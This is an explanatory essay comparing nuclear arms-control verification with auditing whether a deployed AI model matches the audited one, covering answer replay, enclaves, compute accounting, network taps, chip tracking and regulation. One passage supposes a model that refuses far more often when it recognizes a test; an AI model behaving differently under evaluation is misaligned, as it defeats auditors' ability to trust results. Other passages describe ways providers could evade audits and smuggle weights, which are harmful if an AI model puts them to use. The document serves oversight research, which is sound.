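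5. The auditor replays the answers.

As in the Princeton neutron protocol, the inspected party has to finish its preparations before the other side chooses.

A commitment prevents later changes but not false entries. The provider could send customers answers from a cheap model and log answers from the audited one. To expose this, it could have to give each customer a signed receipt for comparing the answer they received with the log entry. (Answers missing from the log altogether are a problem of completeness.)

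The provider should not choose the seeds either, since it could try many until one happened to fit a short substituted answer. Customers could set them, and *DiFR* already calls on providers to allow this. Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service, also complicates replay. A small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them, so the provider would have to log how it arrived at each token. The researchers have sketched a way to check such logs but have not tested it.

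The prompt in the log has to be exactly what the model received, including any hidden instructions. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes that affected Anthropic's coding tool and two related products. Anthropic's API and the systems that run the model were unaffected. Replaying the answers would probably have found nothing wrong, because the model was running correctly on what it received. An auditor would also have to compare the logged prompts and settings with those in the audited configuration.

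### Who holds the weights and who sees the prompts

Replay needs a trusted copy of the weights. For an open model, anyone with suitable hardware can keep one. For a closed model, the provider can use Token-DiFR to check its own service. Such a check might have revealed the faults in Anthropic's service sooner. But customers have no reason to accept a test that a provider runs on itself in private.

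*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the same token score on a separate verification server, isolated from the machines that serve customers. This is meant to catch an attacker who has taken over those machines and is smuggling out the weights by hiding them in ordinary answers. To adapt this for an audit, the provider could keep such a server on its own premises and let an embedded auditor check the server's software and the hash of its weights, or it could use an enclave that attests to both. The weights would stay with the provider, and the enclave would have to process only a few thousand answers instead of all the traffic.

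The same server could keep users' prompts private by acting as an information barrier. It would decrypt the sampled entries, replay them and release only the scores.

Because of this privacy, the auditor can't read a failed answer to find out why it failed unless the user agrees. The provider also has to keep conversations until the replay is over, which may conflict with a promise to delete them immediately. For customers who have that promise, the auditor could replay only conversations that people volunteer or the auditor's own, and the provider might recognize those.

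## Accounting for every model that runs: the six-layer proposal of 2025

Replaying a random sample of answers can show whether a provider's log is accurate about the answers in it, but it can't detect a model whose answers never reach the log. Warhead inspectors have the same problem with warheads that a state never declares. To find out how many there are, they need a measure of the total that doesn't come from the state's list.

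### Giving every warhead a passport

Cryptographic records can narrow the gap. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) propose that each side first send the other a commitment to the record of every warhead it declares. Whenever a warhead moves or goes in for repair, its owner adds an entry to that warhead's "passport" and sends a commitment to the entry. Each entry has 11 fields, including the time, the place, the staff involved and the parts that need regular replacement, such as the tritium supply. One field holds the hash of the previous entry, so nobody can rewrite an old entry without breaking the chain.

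Each commitment comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the entry follows the treaty's rules. In one of the paper's examples, a Russian rail shipment that must take between 72 and 80 hours arrives 24 hours late because of a blizzard. Russia can't prove it followed the rule, so it flags an exception and reveals the reason. The United States then either accepts the explanation or asks for consultations. At agreed intervals, each side also picks some of the other's commitments and asks to see particular fields.

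This makes hiding warheads harder. If inspectors found a warhead at a site where the records showed none, the owner could not produce a backdated entry. A state with 50 secret warheads would have to keep them away from every place inspectors might visit and service them with unrecorded parts and staff.

A warhead that never enters the system has no passport to challenge, and the proofs can't reveal the omission because they only show that each entry follows properly from the one before. Perry and Zhukov rely on the two countries' existing inventory databases for accurate entries. They argue that states keep these accurate because losing track of a warhead is dangerous and foreign intelligence might expose a fake database. This is a good reason to think a state wouldn't falsify its whole inventory, but it could keep a separate list of 50 warheads just as carefully. Perry and Zhukov accept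 that a treaty would still need on-site inspections.

The prototype takes about 37 minutes to prepare each proof and less than 25 milliseconds to check it. The project team demonstrated a version to the US State Department in 2023.

### What an AI company could leave out

The smallest omission is an answer missing from the log. Publishing the log's hash prevents later deletions, but doesn't show whether an answer was left out beforehand. Attestation can help if the hardware also counts the records it signs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that chips could store this count in a tamper-resistant form. If the count is 1,000,000 and the log has 999,000 entries, 1,000 are missing. Spot checks of the log would not find them, but customers with signed receipts could check whether the log includes their own answers. If 1% of answers were missing,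 checking 299 random receipts would again give a 95% chance of finding a gap.

A company could also omit a model that it runs only for its staff or for selected customers. Baker and colleagues' examples of such uses include disinformation farms, cyberattacks and unsafe research, none of which would show up in tests of a public product. The usual methods are much less useful here because a signed list of hashes identifies only the models on the list, an enclave's attestation doesn't cover other servers, and spot checks cover only services the auditor knows about. An embedded auditor could ask which jobs ran on which chips, but would still need a way to tell whether the answer was complete.

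The largest omission is an entire cluster, a group of AI chips linked to work as one large computer. Inspectors cannot hash files, query enclaves or sample logs on a cluster that nobody has declared.

### Four questions and six layers

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the US research organization RAND, tried to cover all of these omissions. Their working paper of July 2025 draws on 18 expert interviews and has treaties between rival states in mind. It covers AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, and divides the problem into four questions:

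| Question | How Larch's maker could cheat |
| --- | --- |
| Did the declared jobs run as described? | It says a cluster served the audited snapshot, but the cluster served another model |
| Do the declared models, data and code follow the rules? | It openly declares the September version and hopes nobody notices that it skipped a required test |
| Did the declared clusters run anything else? | It runs an unlisted model on spare chips |
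| Are there any undeclared clusters? | It fills a warehouse with chips registered to another company |

The first question is about substitution and the last two are about completeness. A cheat will exploit whichever question inspectors are worst at checking. If inspectors caught 99% of violations under three of the questions but only 20% under the fourth, a well-informed cheat would have an 80% chance of escaping detection.

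The paper then describes six "layers" of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that together address all four questions, so in principle any one layer could be enough.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip features | AI chips sign records of what they ran, or refuse to run without approval | Researchers have repeatedly broken such features, and a fix could mean replacing millions of chips |
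| Network taps | Separate devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared jobs | The strongest version requires redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use, and trusted computers rerun samples of the declared jobs | The measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations privately | Those involved may be few and loyal |
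| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Employees may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted communications and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The layers that depend on people need the least new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a project on that scale would be hard to keep secret. To protect whistleblowers, a company could be required to send all its relevant employees on equally long visits to a building the inspectors control, so that it would not know who had talked. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this layer will weaken if AI takes over more of the work.

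If all six layers worked independently and each missed half of all violations, only one violation in 64 would escape them all. In practice the layers are not independent. For instance, chips that cannot run without approval are no help until someone has used other methods to find the chip factories, and perhaps the older clusters.

### What could hide in 10% of a cluster

The proposal relies on compute accounting, which means measuring how much computing took place and checking that the declared jobs add up to that amount. Baker and colleagues chose to count computing because AI chips are specialized and take up a lot of space, whereas data and algorithms are easy to hide and electricity has many other uses.

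In the simplest version, inspectors count the hours that chips were active and estimate how many of those hours the declared jobs needed:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. It can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%.

Suppose Larch's maker runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and its declared jobs explain 90% of them. The other 720,000 chip-hours equal 1,000 chips running all month. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, a good deal could hide there:

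- An untested 70-billion-weight model running at 10% utilization could write about 1.9 trillion tokens, or six billion answers of 300 tokens.
- At 40% utilization, the company could train a new model of that size on about 2.5 trillion tokens.

Inspectors would notice a project that used half the cluster all month, because half the computing time would be unexplained. But if they tolerate a 10% gap each month, a company could use that 10% for ten months and get as much computing as the whole cluster provides in one. Inspectors therefore have to add up the unexplained hours across months. They also need a smaller percentage tolerance for larger clusters, since 10% of 100,000 chips is 10,000 chips, well within the range the proposal is meant to detect.

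The missing 10% may also have an innocent explanation. If inspectors assume 50% utilization and the company's engineers manage only 45%, honestly declared jobs will account for 90% of the hours. Assuming too low a figure is worse, because engineers who reach 55% could do enough declared work in 91% of the time to account for every hour, leaving the other 9% free for something else. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to assume high utilization and, if necessary, help honest companies achieve it.

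A company could also inflate its declared work by claiming the same job twice or padding its code with useless operations. Inspectors could look for duplicates and examine the code, but according to the paper, padding is the hardest of these tricks to detect.

Power meters offer another check. When thousands of chips train a model together, they work in step, which gives the cluster's power use a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) searched for this rhythm in simulated data. With a 1% false-alarm rate, their method detected at least 96% of training runs that an operator had declared as inference (answering questions) but not otherwise disguised. The best disguise, varying the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a day. In small-scale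 training, this disguise also required 93–267% more computing to reach the same result.

This would make it harder to train a model in the unexplained 10%, but it would not reveal an unlisted model that only answers questions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

### Looking for undeclared clusters

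This accounting doesn't cover clusters that inspectors don't know about. To find them, Baker and colleagues propose a chain of custody for AI chips. Inspectors would check the location and owner of a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction. They would draw the sample from factory records so that they would not depend on the owner's list.

The paper cites an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. If a state had diverted 10,000 of 4 million chips to a secret site, an inspector who asked to see about 1,200 chips chosen at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one diverted chip. The state could present a different chip instead, so each chip would need an identity that is hard to forge. Chips sold before tracking began are a bigger problem, because inspectors would have to trace them afterwards.

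Infrared images can reveal the heat of a hidden data centre, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but Baker and colleagues warn that images could miss one that is underwater or disguised. A developer could also spread its work over many small sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to track and inspect AI hardware, leaves consumer graphics chips out of its analysis. If those chips became good enough for a large secret project, the two papers' chip-tracking methods would miss the project, though it would probably need many accomplices.

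### A design with no chip that both sides must trust

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, doubts that totals are enough. In this 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, Cankaya argues that figures such as total training operations reveal little about whether a state is following detailed rules. The draft instead calls for evidence that can identify every single run of a model. The system would work like this:

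1. A group of AI servers, perhaps a few hundred chips, sits inside a sealed perimeter. Everything that enters or leaves must cross a monitored data link.
2. A network tap on the link hashes all the traffic and sends the inspector only the hashes. The operator keeps the data and computes the same hashes, to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.
3. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed room in the data centre.
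4. At least three sets of computers in the room rerun the job and check it against the rules. The operator trusts one set, the inspector another and a third party the last.
5. If they agree, both sides see a brief result. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

The only parts both sides have to trust are simple ones without digital logic, such as the glass splitters that copy light from one fibre into two. Cankaya's reason comes from warhead inspection, where researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust. In Cankaya's judgement, they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

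The tap records traffic whether or not the operator logs it, so it addresses the problem of missing answers. It also covers internal models, because employees' requests cross the same link as customers' requests. In the 10,000-chip example, six billion secret answers would have to pass through the taps, and the operator would have to explain them.

An operator might try to smuggle data out by radio or along the power lines instead. Cankaya thinks inspectors can keep such leaks below kilobits per second but can't stop them entirely. At 16 bits per token, a leak of one kilobit per second would carry about 18,000 answers of 300 tokens each day. At that rate, smuggling out a secretly trained model with 70 billion weights would take about 35 years.

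Work whose results stay inside the perimeter is harder to detect. One option is to fill the servers' memory with random data and check that they can return it, which shows that there is no room for anything else. Another is resource accounting, but that part of the draft is still mostly blank. The design also applies only to clusters that inspectors know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which develops a version of the tap, explicitly excludes undeclared clusters.

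### What exists so far

Nobody has built either system in full, but some parts exist. AI chips with security features are on sale. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a trial in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected each other's code and ran it on private data without revealing the data. Harack thinks this approach could be used at scale now for commercial models, though it might not withstand a determined attack by a great power. However, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says current versions typically aren't practical for running the largest models at scale, because those models' weights take up several terabytes of memory.

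Network taps are ordinary equipment elsewhere. Cankaya notes that the operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its traffic. Engineers still have to show that taps can copy the fastest links inside AI data centres and withstand attack by a state. For power monitoring, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings from real NVIDIA chips running training hidden inside a declared serving workload, which should allow more realistic tests than simulations do. Experiments with wiping memory have only just begun.

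Baker and colleagues list the problems that remain unsolved. For chip features, they need a way to confirm which code and weights a chip is using, even if the owner disguises them, and a way to check that a finished chip matches its published design. For network taps, nobody yet knows how to prove from the copied data that a cluster ran only the declared job. For analog sensors, inspectors need tests that catch data and code written to fool a partial rerun, and better predictions of how fast a job should run and how much power it should use. Baker and colleagues also call for tamper-proof enclosures, pilot projects and attempts by skilled attackers to break the designs. They leave out the three layers that depend on people, partly because their research was unclassified.

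### The objection that this is too intrusive

A system that can account for every large AI job could also expose trade secrets and users' conversations. Baker and colleagues raise this objection themselves and add that verification could slow innovation and concentrate power among those who run it.

Their main reply is that inspectors don't need to see the data. A sealed computer can examine it and release only a verdict, much as an information barrier does for a warhead. Harack argues that this is safer than sending people, because both sides can read every byte of a program in advance, while a human inspector will remember what they saw. Limiting the rules to projects with thousands of chips would also exempt most companies. A list of data centres could become a list of military targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where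 their nuclear bases were.

These replies address concerns about secrecy better than concerns about power. An inspector who can approve or block AI chips has power over their owners. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action, but leave open who those parties would be. *How to Catch a GPU* considers only technical feasibility and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty questions.

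Rerunning old jobs, like replay, requires stored prompts, so users' privacy is also unsettled. Baker and colleagues suggest storing prompts for only a few days, exempting small customers, or letting large ones keep their own records. Cankaya wants to be able to recheck old records with better software, so that a cheat can't know which tricks will still work in a few years. This makes cheating riskier only if someone keeps the conversations for that long.

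## Where models differ from warheads

Unlike warheads, models are easy to copy, do their harm while people are using them, change often, and can have faults that the audit missed. Each difference makes some part of an auditor's job easier or harder than an inspector's.

### Copies

A test like TRIS needs a tolerance because no two warheads are exactly alike, and a good enough dummy can pass within that tolerance. An inspector can compare weight files exactly, because two copies can be identical to the last bit.

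Because models can be copied, there is also no need to guard a single reference item for years, a task that troubled the Sandia panel. Anyone can keep an exact copy of an open model, and the developer can keep one of a closed model. Facchini reports that Anthropic promises to preserve its models' weights for as long as the company exists. With Anthropic's permission, an auditor could replay an answer years after customers had lost access to the model.

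Easy copying also helps a cheat. Larch's 140-gigabyte file fits on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit connection could transfer it in under two minutes. A warhead can be in only one place, so inspectors who watch workers take one apart know the stockpile has shrunk by one. If they watch an engineer delete a model, they still don't know whether there are other copies, which makes it very hard to verify a promise that a dangerous model no longer exists.

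Experts disagree about how much physical evidence AI leaves. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast nuclear weapons, which need a lot of infrastructure, with AI, which is digital and advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that training a leading model is still a fairly visible industrial event, because it takes many chips and a lot of power and coordination. Both can be right, since Daley's point applies to making the first copy of a model, and later copies need no such effort. Serving millions of people from a hidden copy would take enough computing for inspectors to notice, but a small group could use one on a single server. Daley therefore warns that a detection system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden training run only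 after someone has copied the model.

So copying makes substitution easier to detect for anyone who can reach the file, and makes completeness much harder to establish.

### Harm in use

A dummy warhead is harmless, but it matters in a dismantling programme because its owner still has the real weapon. An inspector who exposes the dummy still has to find that weapon. When a provider substitutes an untested model for the audited one, any harm, such as bad medical advice, comes from the substitute itself. An auditor who detects the substitution has therefore found the source of the harm, and the provider can stop it by switching back to the audited model.

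The auditor can also tolerate more undetected substitutions than a warhead inspector can. If the auditor reliably replays 299 random answers and finds none from another model, they can be 95% confident that less than 1% of all answers came from one, which limits how many users were exposed to it. A 1% rate is much more worrying for warheads, because if 1% of 1,000 declared warheads are fakes, the owner may have ten real ones hidden elsewhere.

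This advantage disappears when a single answer can do great damage, for example by helping someone build a weapon. It is also smaller if the auditor is slow. An inspector can refuse to count a warhead as dismantled until it passes the test, but replay checks answers that people have already read. If Larch gives a million answers a day and 1% come from an untested model, users could receive 300,000 answers from that model before a monthly check. Attestation avoids this delay because the customer's software can check the server before sending the question.

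A substitute may also be as good as the audited model, or better. Detecting it then prevents no harm, but it shows that the audit no longer applies to the deployed model.

### Change

A warhead type can stay the same for years, so inspectors could use one template throughout a treaty. Larch, however, changed in March, April, June and September of a single year.

Facchini's repeated audit of GPT-4.1's investment decisions was part of a larger study, published in November 2026, of how long such audits stay valid. Each run combined 36 founder names with six universities to make 216 profiles, and the model assessed each profile 25 times. Facchini did runs in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, and the October round used startup pitches from six industries. The whole study made 248,400 calls to models from five providers.

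The main bias kept the same direction, with founders from elite universities receiving more money in all 16 runs of the original pitch. In October 2026 the premium was statistically clear in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The size of the bias did not last. This table compares older models with the successors that their providers offered in September 2026:

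| Older model and successor | Premium in euros | Premium in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12,966 → 24,987 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 32,141 → 21,051 | 0.42 → 0.41 |
| DeepSeek: V3.1, V4 Pro | 31,421 → 75,055 | 0.24 → 0.77 |
| Mistral: Large 2411, Large 2512 | 24,084 → 19,691 | 0.23 → 0.51 |

Whether the bias grew can even depend on the measure. From the older Mistral model to the newer one, the premium fell in euros but more than doubled in standard deviations, because the newer model's amounts varied much less overall.

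The bias also took a different form in DeepSeek's successor. The gap between how often the model funded elite founders and how often it funded others grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in the amounts it gave to those it funded shrank from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who rechecked only the amounts would have reported that the bias had fallen by more than two-thirds.

Each successor differed significantly from its predecessor when all nine measured effects are considered together. But only DeepSeek's change in the elite premium remained significant after the strictest correction, and only the two OpenAI models ran on the same day. In the other three comparisons, the effect of changing the model can't be separated from a year of other changes.

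#### When an audit expires

Facchini does not estimate how long an audit stays valid, and the results suggest that no single period would suit every model. Over five weeks in autumn 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Mistral Large and GPT-4.1 showed no change that remained statistically significant after correction. Over the same period, the elite premium in Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, although the model's name stayed the same. Facchini repeated each audit only once, so the rise could be ordinary variation between runs.

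New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to get an independent bias audit of the AI hiring tools they use, and each audit is valid for up to a year. Facchini found no notice period that long. OpenAI and Mistral both promise six months' notice before they retire a generally available model, but each gave only three months for its model in the study. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company did not give a reason. It will shut down GPT-4.1, the last of the four models audited in 2025, on January 14, 2027.

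The companies make these promises in documentation that they can edit. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same. Anthropic makes the firmest promise that a fixed name will keep referring to the same model, but the promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. In July 2026, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new filter.

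Facchini recommends auditing whole families of models, since the direction of the bias persisted from one model to the next. This suits a bias that nearly every model shares, but it would help little with Larch's refusal rate, which a single update could change. Facchini also recommends a new audit whenever the model changes, and a label on every response identifying the version that produced it. These measures are more widely useful.

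#### What the law requires after a change

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 do not require a provider to prove that the served model is the audited one. They rely mostly on providers to reassess their models and report changes.

The EU has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice offers one way to meet them. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Under the code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company gives the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on sale. The report includes the system prompt and describes the versions on offer.

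The company must update the report if something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, such as further training, new tools or more computation per answer. If it makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a full new risk assessment before offering the changed model. It must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when a model's abilities and behaviour have not changed.

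The company decides whether a change is material, and the AI Office receives a description of the model but no proof of what is running. The EU's documentation form has an entry for "model authenticity". According to a copy from IBF Solutions, a company that distributes its model's files can enter a secure hash there, and one that offers a service can enter its web address. A web address doesn't show which model is running behind it, and the form requires this evidence only "where available".

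The EU could check for itself whether a deployed model is the one that was audited. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the date when the European Commission could begin requesting access to models and ordering recalls. The Commission could then investigate, but providers have no standing duty to prove that the two models match.

The code also lets a company rely on its assessment of one model when it releases another that is "similarly safe or safer". In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker gives the example of a company releasing models called Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar protections, it has little more to do for them. This resembles a template comparison, but it compares the models' risk, so two quite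 different models can pass.

California requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one (Mayer Brown, 2025). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the New York and Illinois laws use the same core template.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lets large developers judge when a modification is substantial enough to report, but they must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide. They must also summarize their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, which is meant to help people verify claims about the model. The required contents do not include a hash or the name of the tested snapshot. The law also concerns only catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more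 than 50 people, so it would not cover a change in hiring bias.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to pay for an independent audit every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent. The auditor has to judge whether the developer complied with the rules on frameworks and reports. This does not normally include checking which model customers get. But developers must also follow their own published frameworks. If a developer promised in its framework to check every week that the hash of its production weights matched the assessed model's, the auditor would have to consider whether it had kept that promise.

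#### Three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall argue that words like "material" and "substantial" need measurable thresholds. They propose three triggers, each with its own consequence:

- A capability trigger applies when a model's benchmark results or refusals change by more than a set amount, or when it gains a dangerous ability it did not have before. The provider must carry out a full re-evaluation.
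- A drift trigger applies when answers to a large set of fixed prompts change by more than a set amount. The provider must update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the provider changes part of the deployment, such as the system prompt, a filter, routing or tools. The provider must log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

Applied to Larch, the proposal would work roughly like this:

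| Change | Trigger | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March: weights converted to 8 bits | Drift, if the answers change enough | Updated documentation |
| April: new prompt and looser medical filter | Component, and capability if refusals fall far enough | Disclosure, and possibly re-evaluation |
| June: short questions sent to a smaller model | Component | Disclosure |
| September: new version | Capability, if results change enough | Re-evaluation |

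Quantization is not among the components that Abraham and Bucknall list. The company might therefore not have to disclose the March change if the answers stayed within the thresholds, even though the weight hash would no longer match the audited one.

Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that providers could optimize for the tests. A company could keep its model's answers to the reference questions stable while the model's behaviour changed on other inputs. This could happen unintentionally, because engineers who use the same questions to approve each update will favour updates that pass.

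A provider could also pass by chance. Suppose the audited Larch refused 97% of dangerous requests, and the rule requires a re-evaluation if a 500-question test puts the rate below 95%. An update that lowers the true rate to 94% would still pass about one test in five. If the provider could run the test five times with fresh questions and report only the best result, it would have about a two in three chance of avoiding re-evaluation.

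Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions regularly, or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones. They accept that this would only reduce the problem. An outsider who ran the test once and reported the result would at least stop the company from picking the best run.

The component trigger is harder to game because it depends on whether the company changed something, regardless of test results, but someone has to report the change. An auditor could check for unreported changes by comparing hashes of each component, though many changes would be trivial. A sensible compromise would be to log every change automatically and use the other triggers to decide which ones need a new audit.

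Outsiders also need permission to run tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through broad terms about competing products. They propose legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. The EU code partly addresses this need. Companies that sign it agree to give some independent evaluators free access to models on the market. They also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators follow certain rules.

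### What a match proves

In a warhead inspection, a match with a genuine reference item settles the inspector's question. Fujimoto and Benz give an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles. The treaty banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors used neutron measurements to tell them apart, and identifying the missile was enough to determine whether the treaty allowed it.

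An auditor who matches a served model to the audited model learns only that the audit applies to the served one. If the audit missed a fault, the served model has the same fault. Fujimoto and Benz note that arms inspectors can rely on physical measurements that other experts can check against objective standards. AI has no equivalent test that can detect harmful behaviour before it happens. Researchers are trying to determine what models do by studying their internal workings, but their methods do not yet give evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

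A model that behaves differently when tested is the hardest case. Suppose Larch refuses 98% of dangerous requests when it recognizes a test and 80% when it doesn't. The auditors measure 98%. After deployment, the weight hash matches, the enclave produces a valid attestation, and every replayed answer fits the audited model. These results are all correct, but users get a model that refuses much less often than the audit suggests. Better ways of comparing the deployed model with the audited one cannot fix this, because both have the same problem.

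The remedy has to come from the audit itself. The EU code, as summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires companies to use testing methods that minimize deception by the model and suit the way people are expected to use it. These aims are reasonable, but it is much harder to verify that a company has met them than to verify a hash.

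A match can still help an auditor investigate. Suppose Larch refuses fewer dangerous requests in real use than it did in the audit. Without evidence of a match, the auditor cannot rule out that the company swapped the model, just as Facchini could not for GPT-4.1. If the weights and configuration match, the auditor can rule out a swap and look at how the real requests differ from the test questions and whether the model recognizes tests.

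New discoveries about a snapshot also apply to every copy of it. If a researcher finds a dangerous fault in the January snapshot two years later, every company that has recorded which snapshot it serves can immediately tell whether it is affected.

### Why the comparison is still useful

Daley describes the analogy between arms control and AI as "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that they were equally vulnerable, whereas a country that expects a lasting lead in AI may see no reason to accept limits. This difference applies to treaties between rivals, but a customer who wants to know which model is answering doesn't need a balance of power with the provider.

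The useful part is the method Daley suggests, which is to ask what inspectors need to observe, who has to reveal it, what else they would learn, and whether they would detect a violation in time. These questions work just as well for a small change such as Larch's looser medical filter. An auditor needs to see the filter settings on the servers that answer customers. Only the company can reveal them, because customers see only the answers. Publishing the settings could show people how to get round the filter, so the company should show them to the auditor and publish only a hash with random padding. To protect users in time, the auditor has to see the new settings before they take effect, because a yearly audit could be many months too late.

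The warhead comparison alone would not have produced these answers, because an inspector can ignore how a warhead behaves in use and rarely has to worry that its design changed recently. But someone who read only the AI literature might stop checking once the hashes match, and decades of warhead research have shown how many questions a match can leave unanswered.

Arms control also shows that experts can't settle every question about verification. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a seismologist. Each government was deciding how much uncertainty it could accept. An auditor of Larch faces a similar choice about how many answers to replay. The auditor can use statistics to estimate the consequences of each option, but someone still has to decide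 how many users may receive answers from an untested model.
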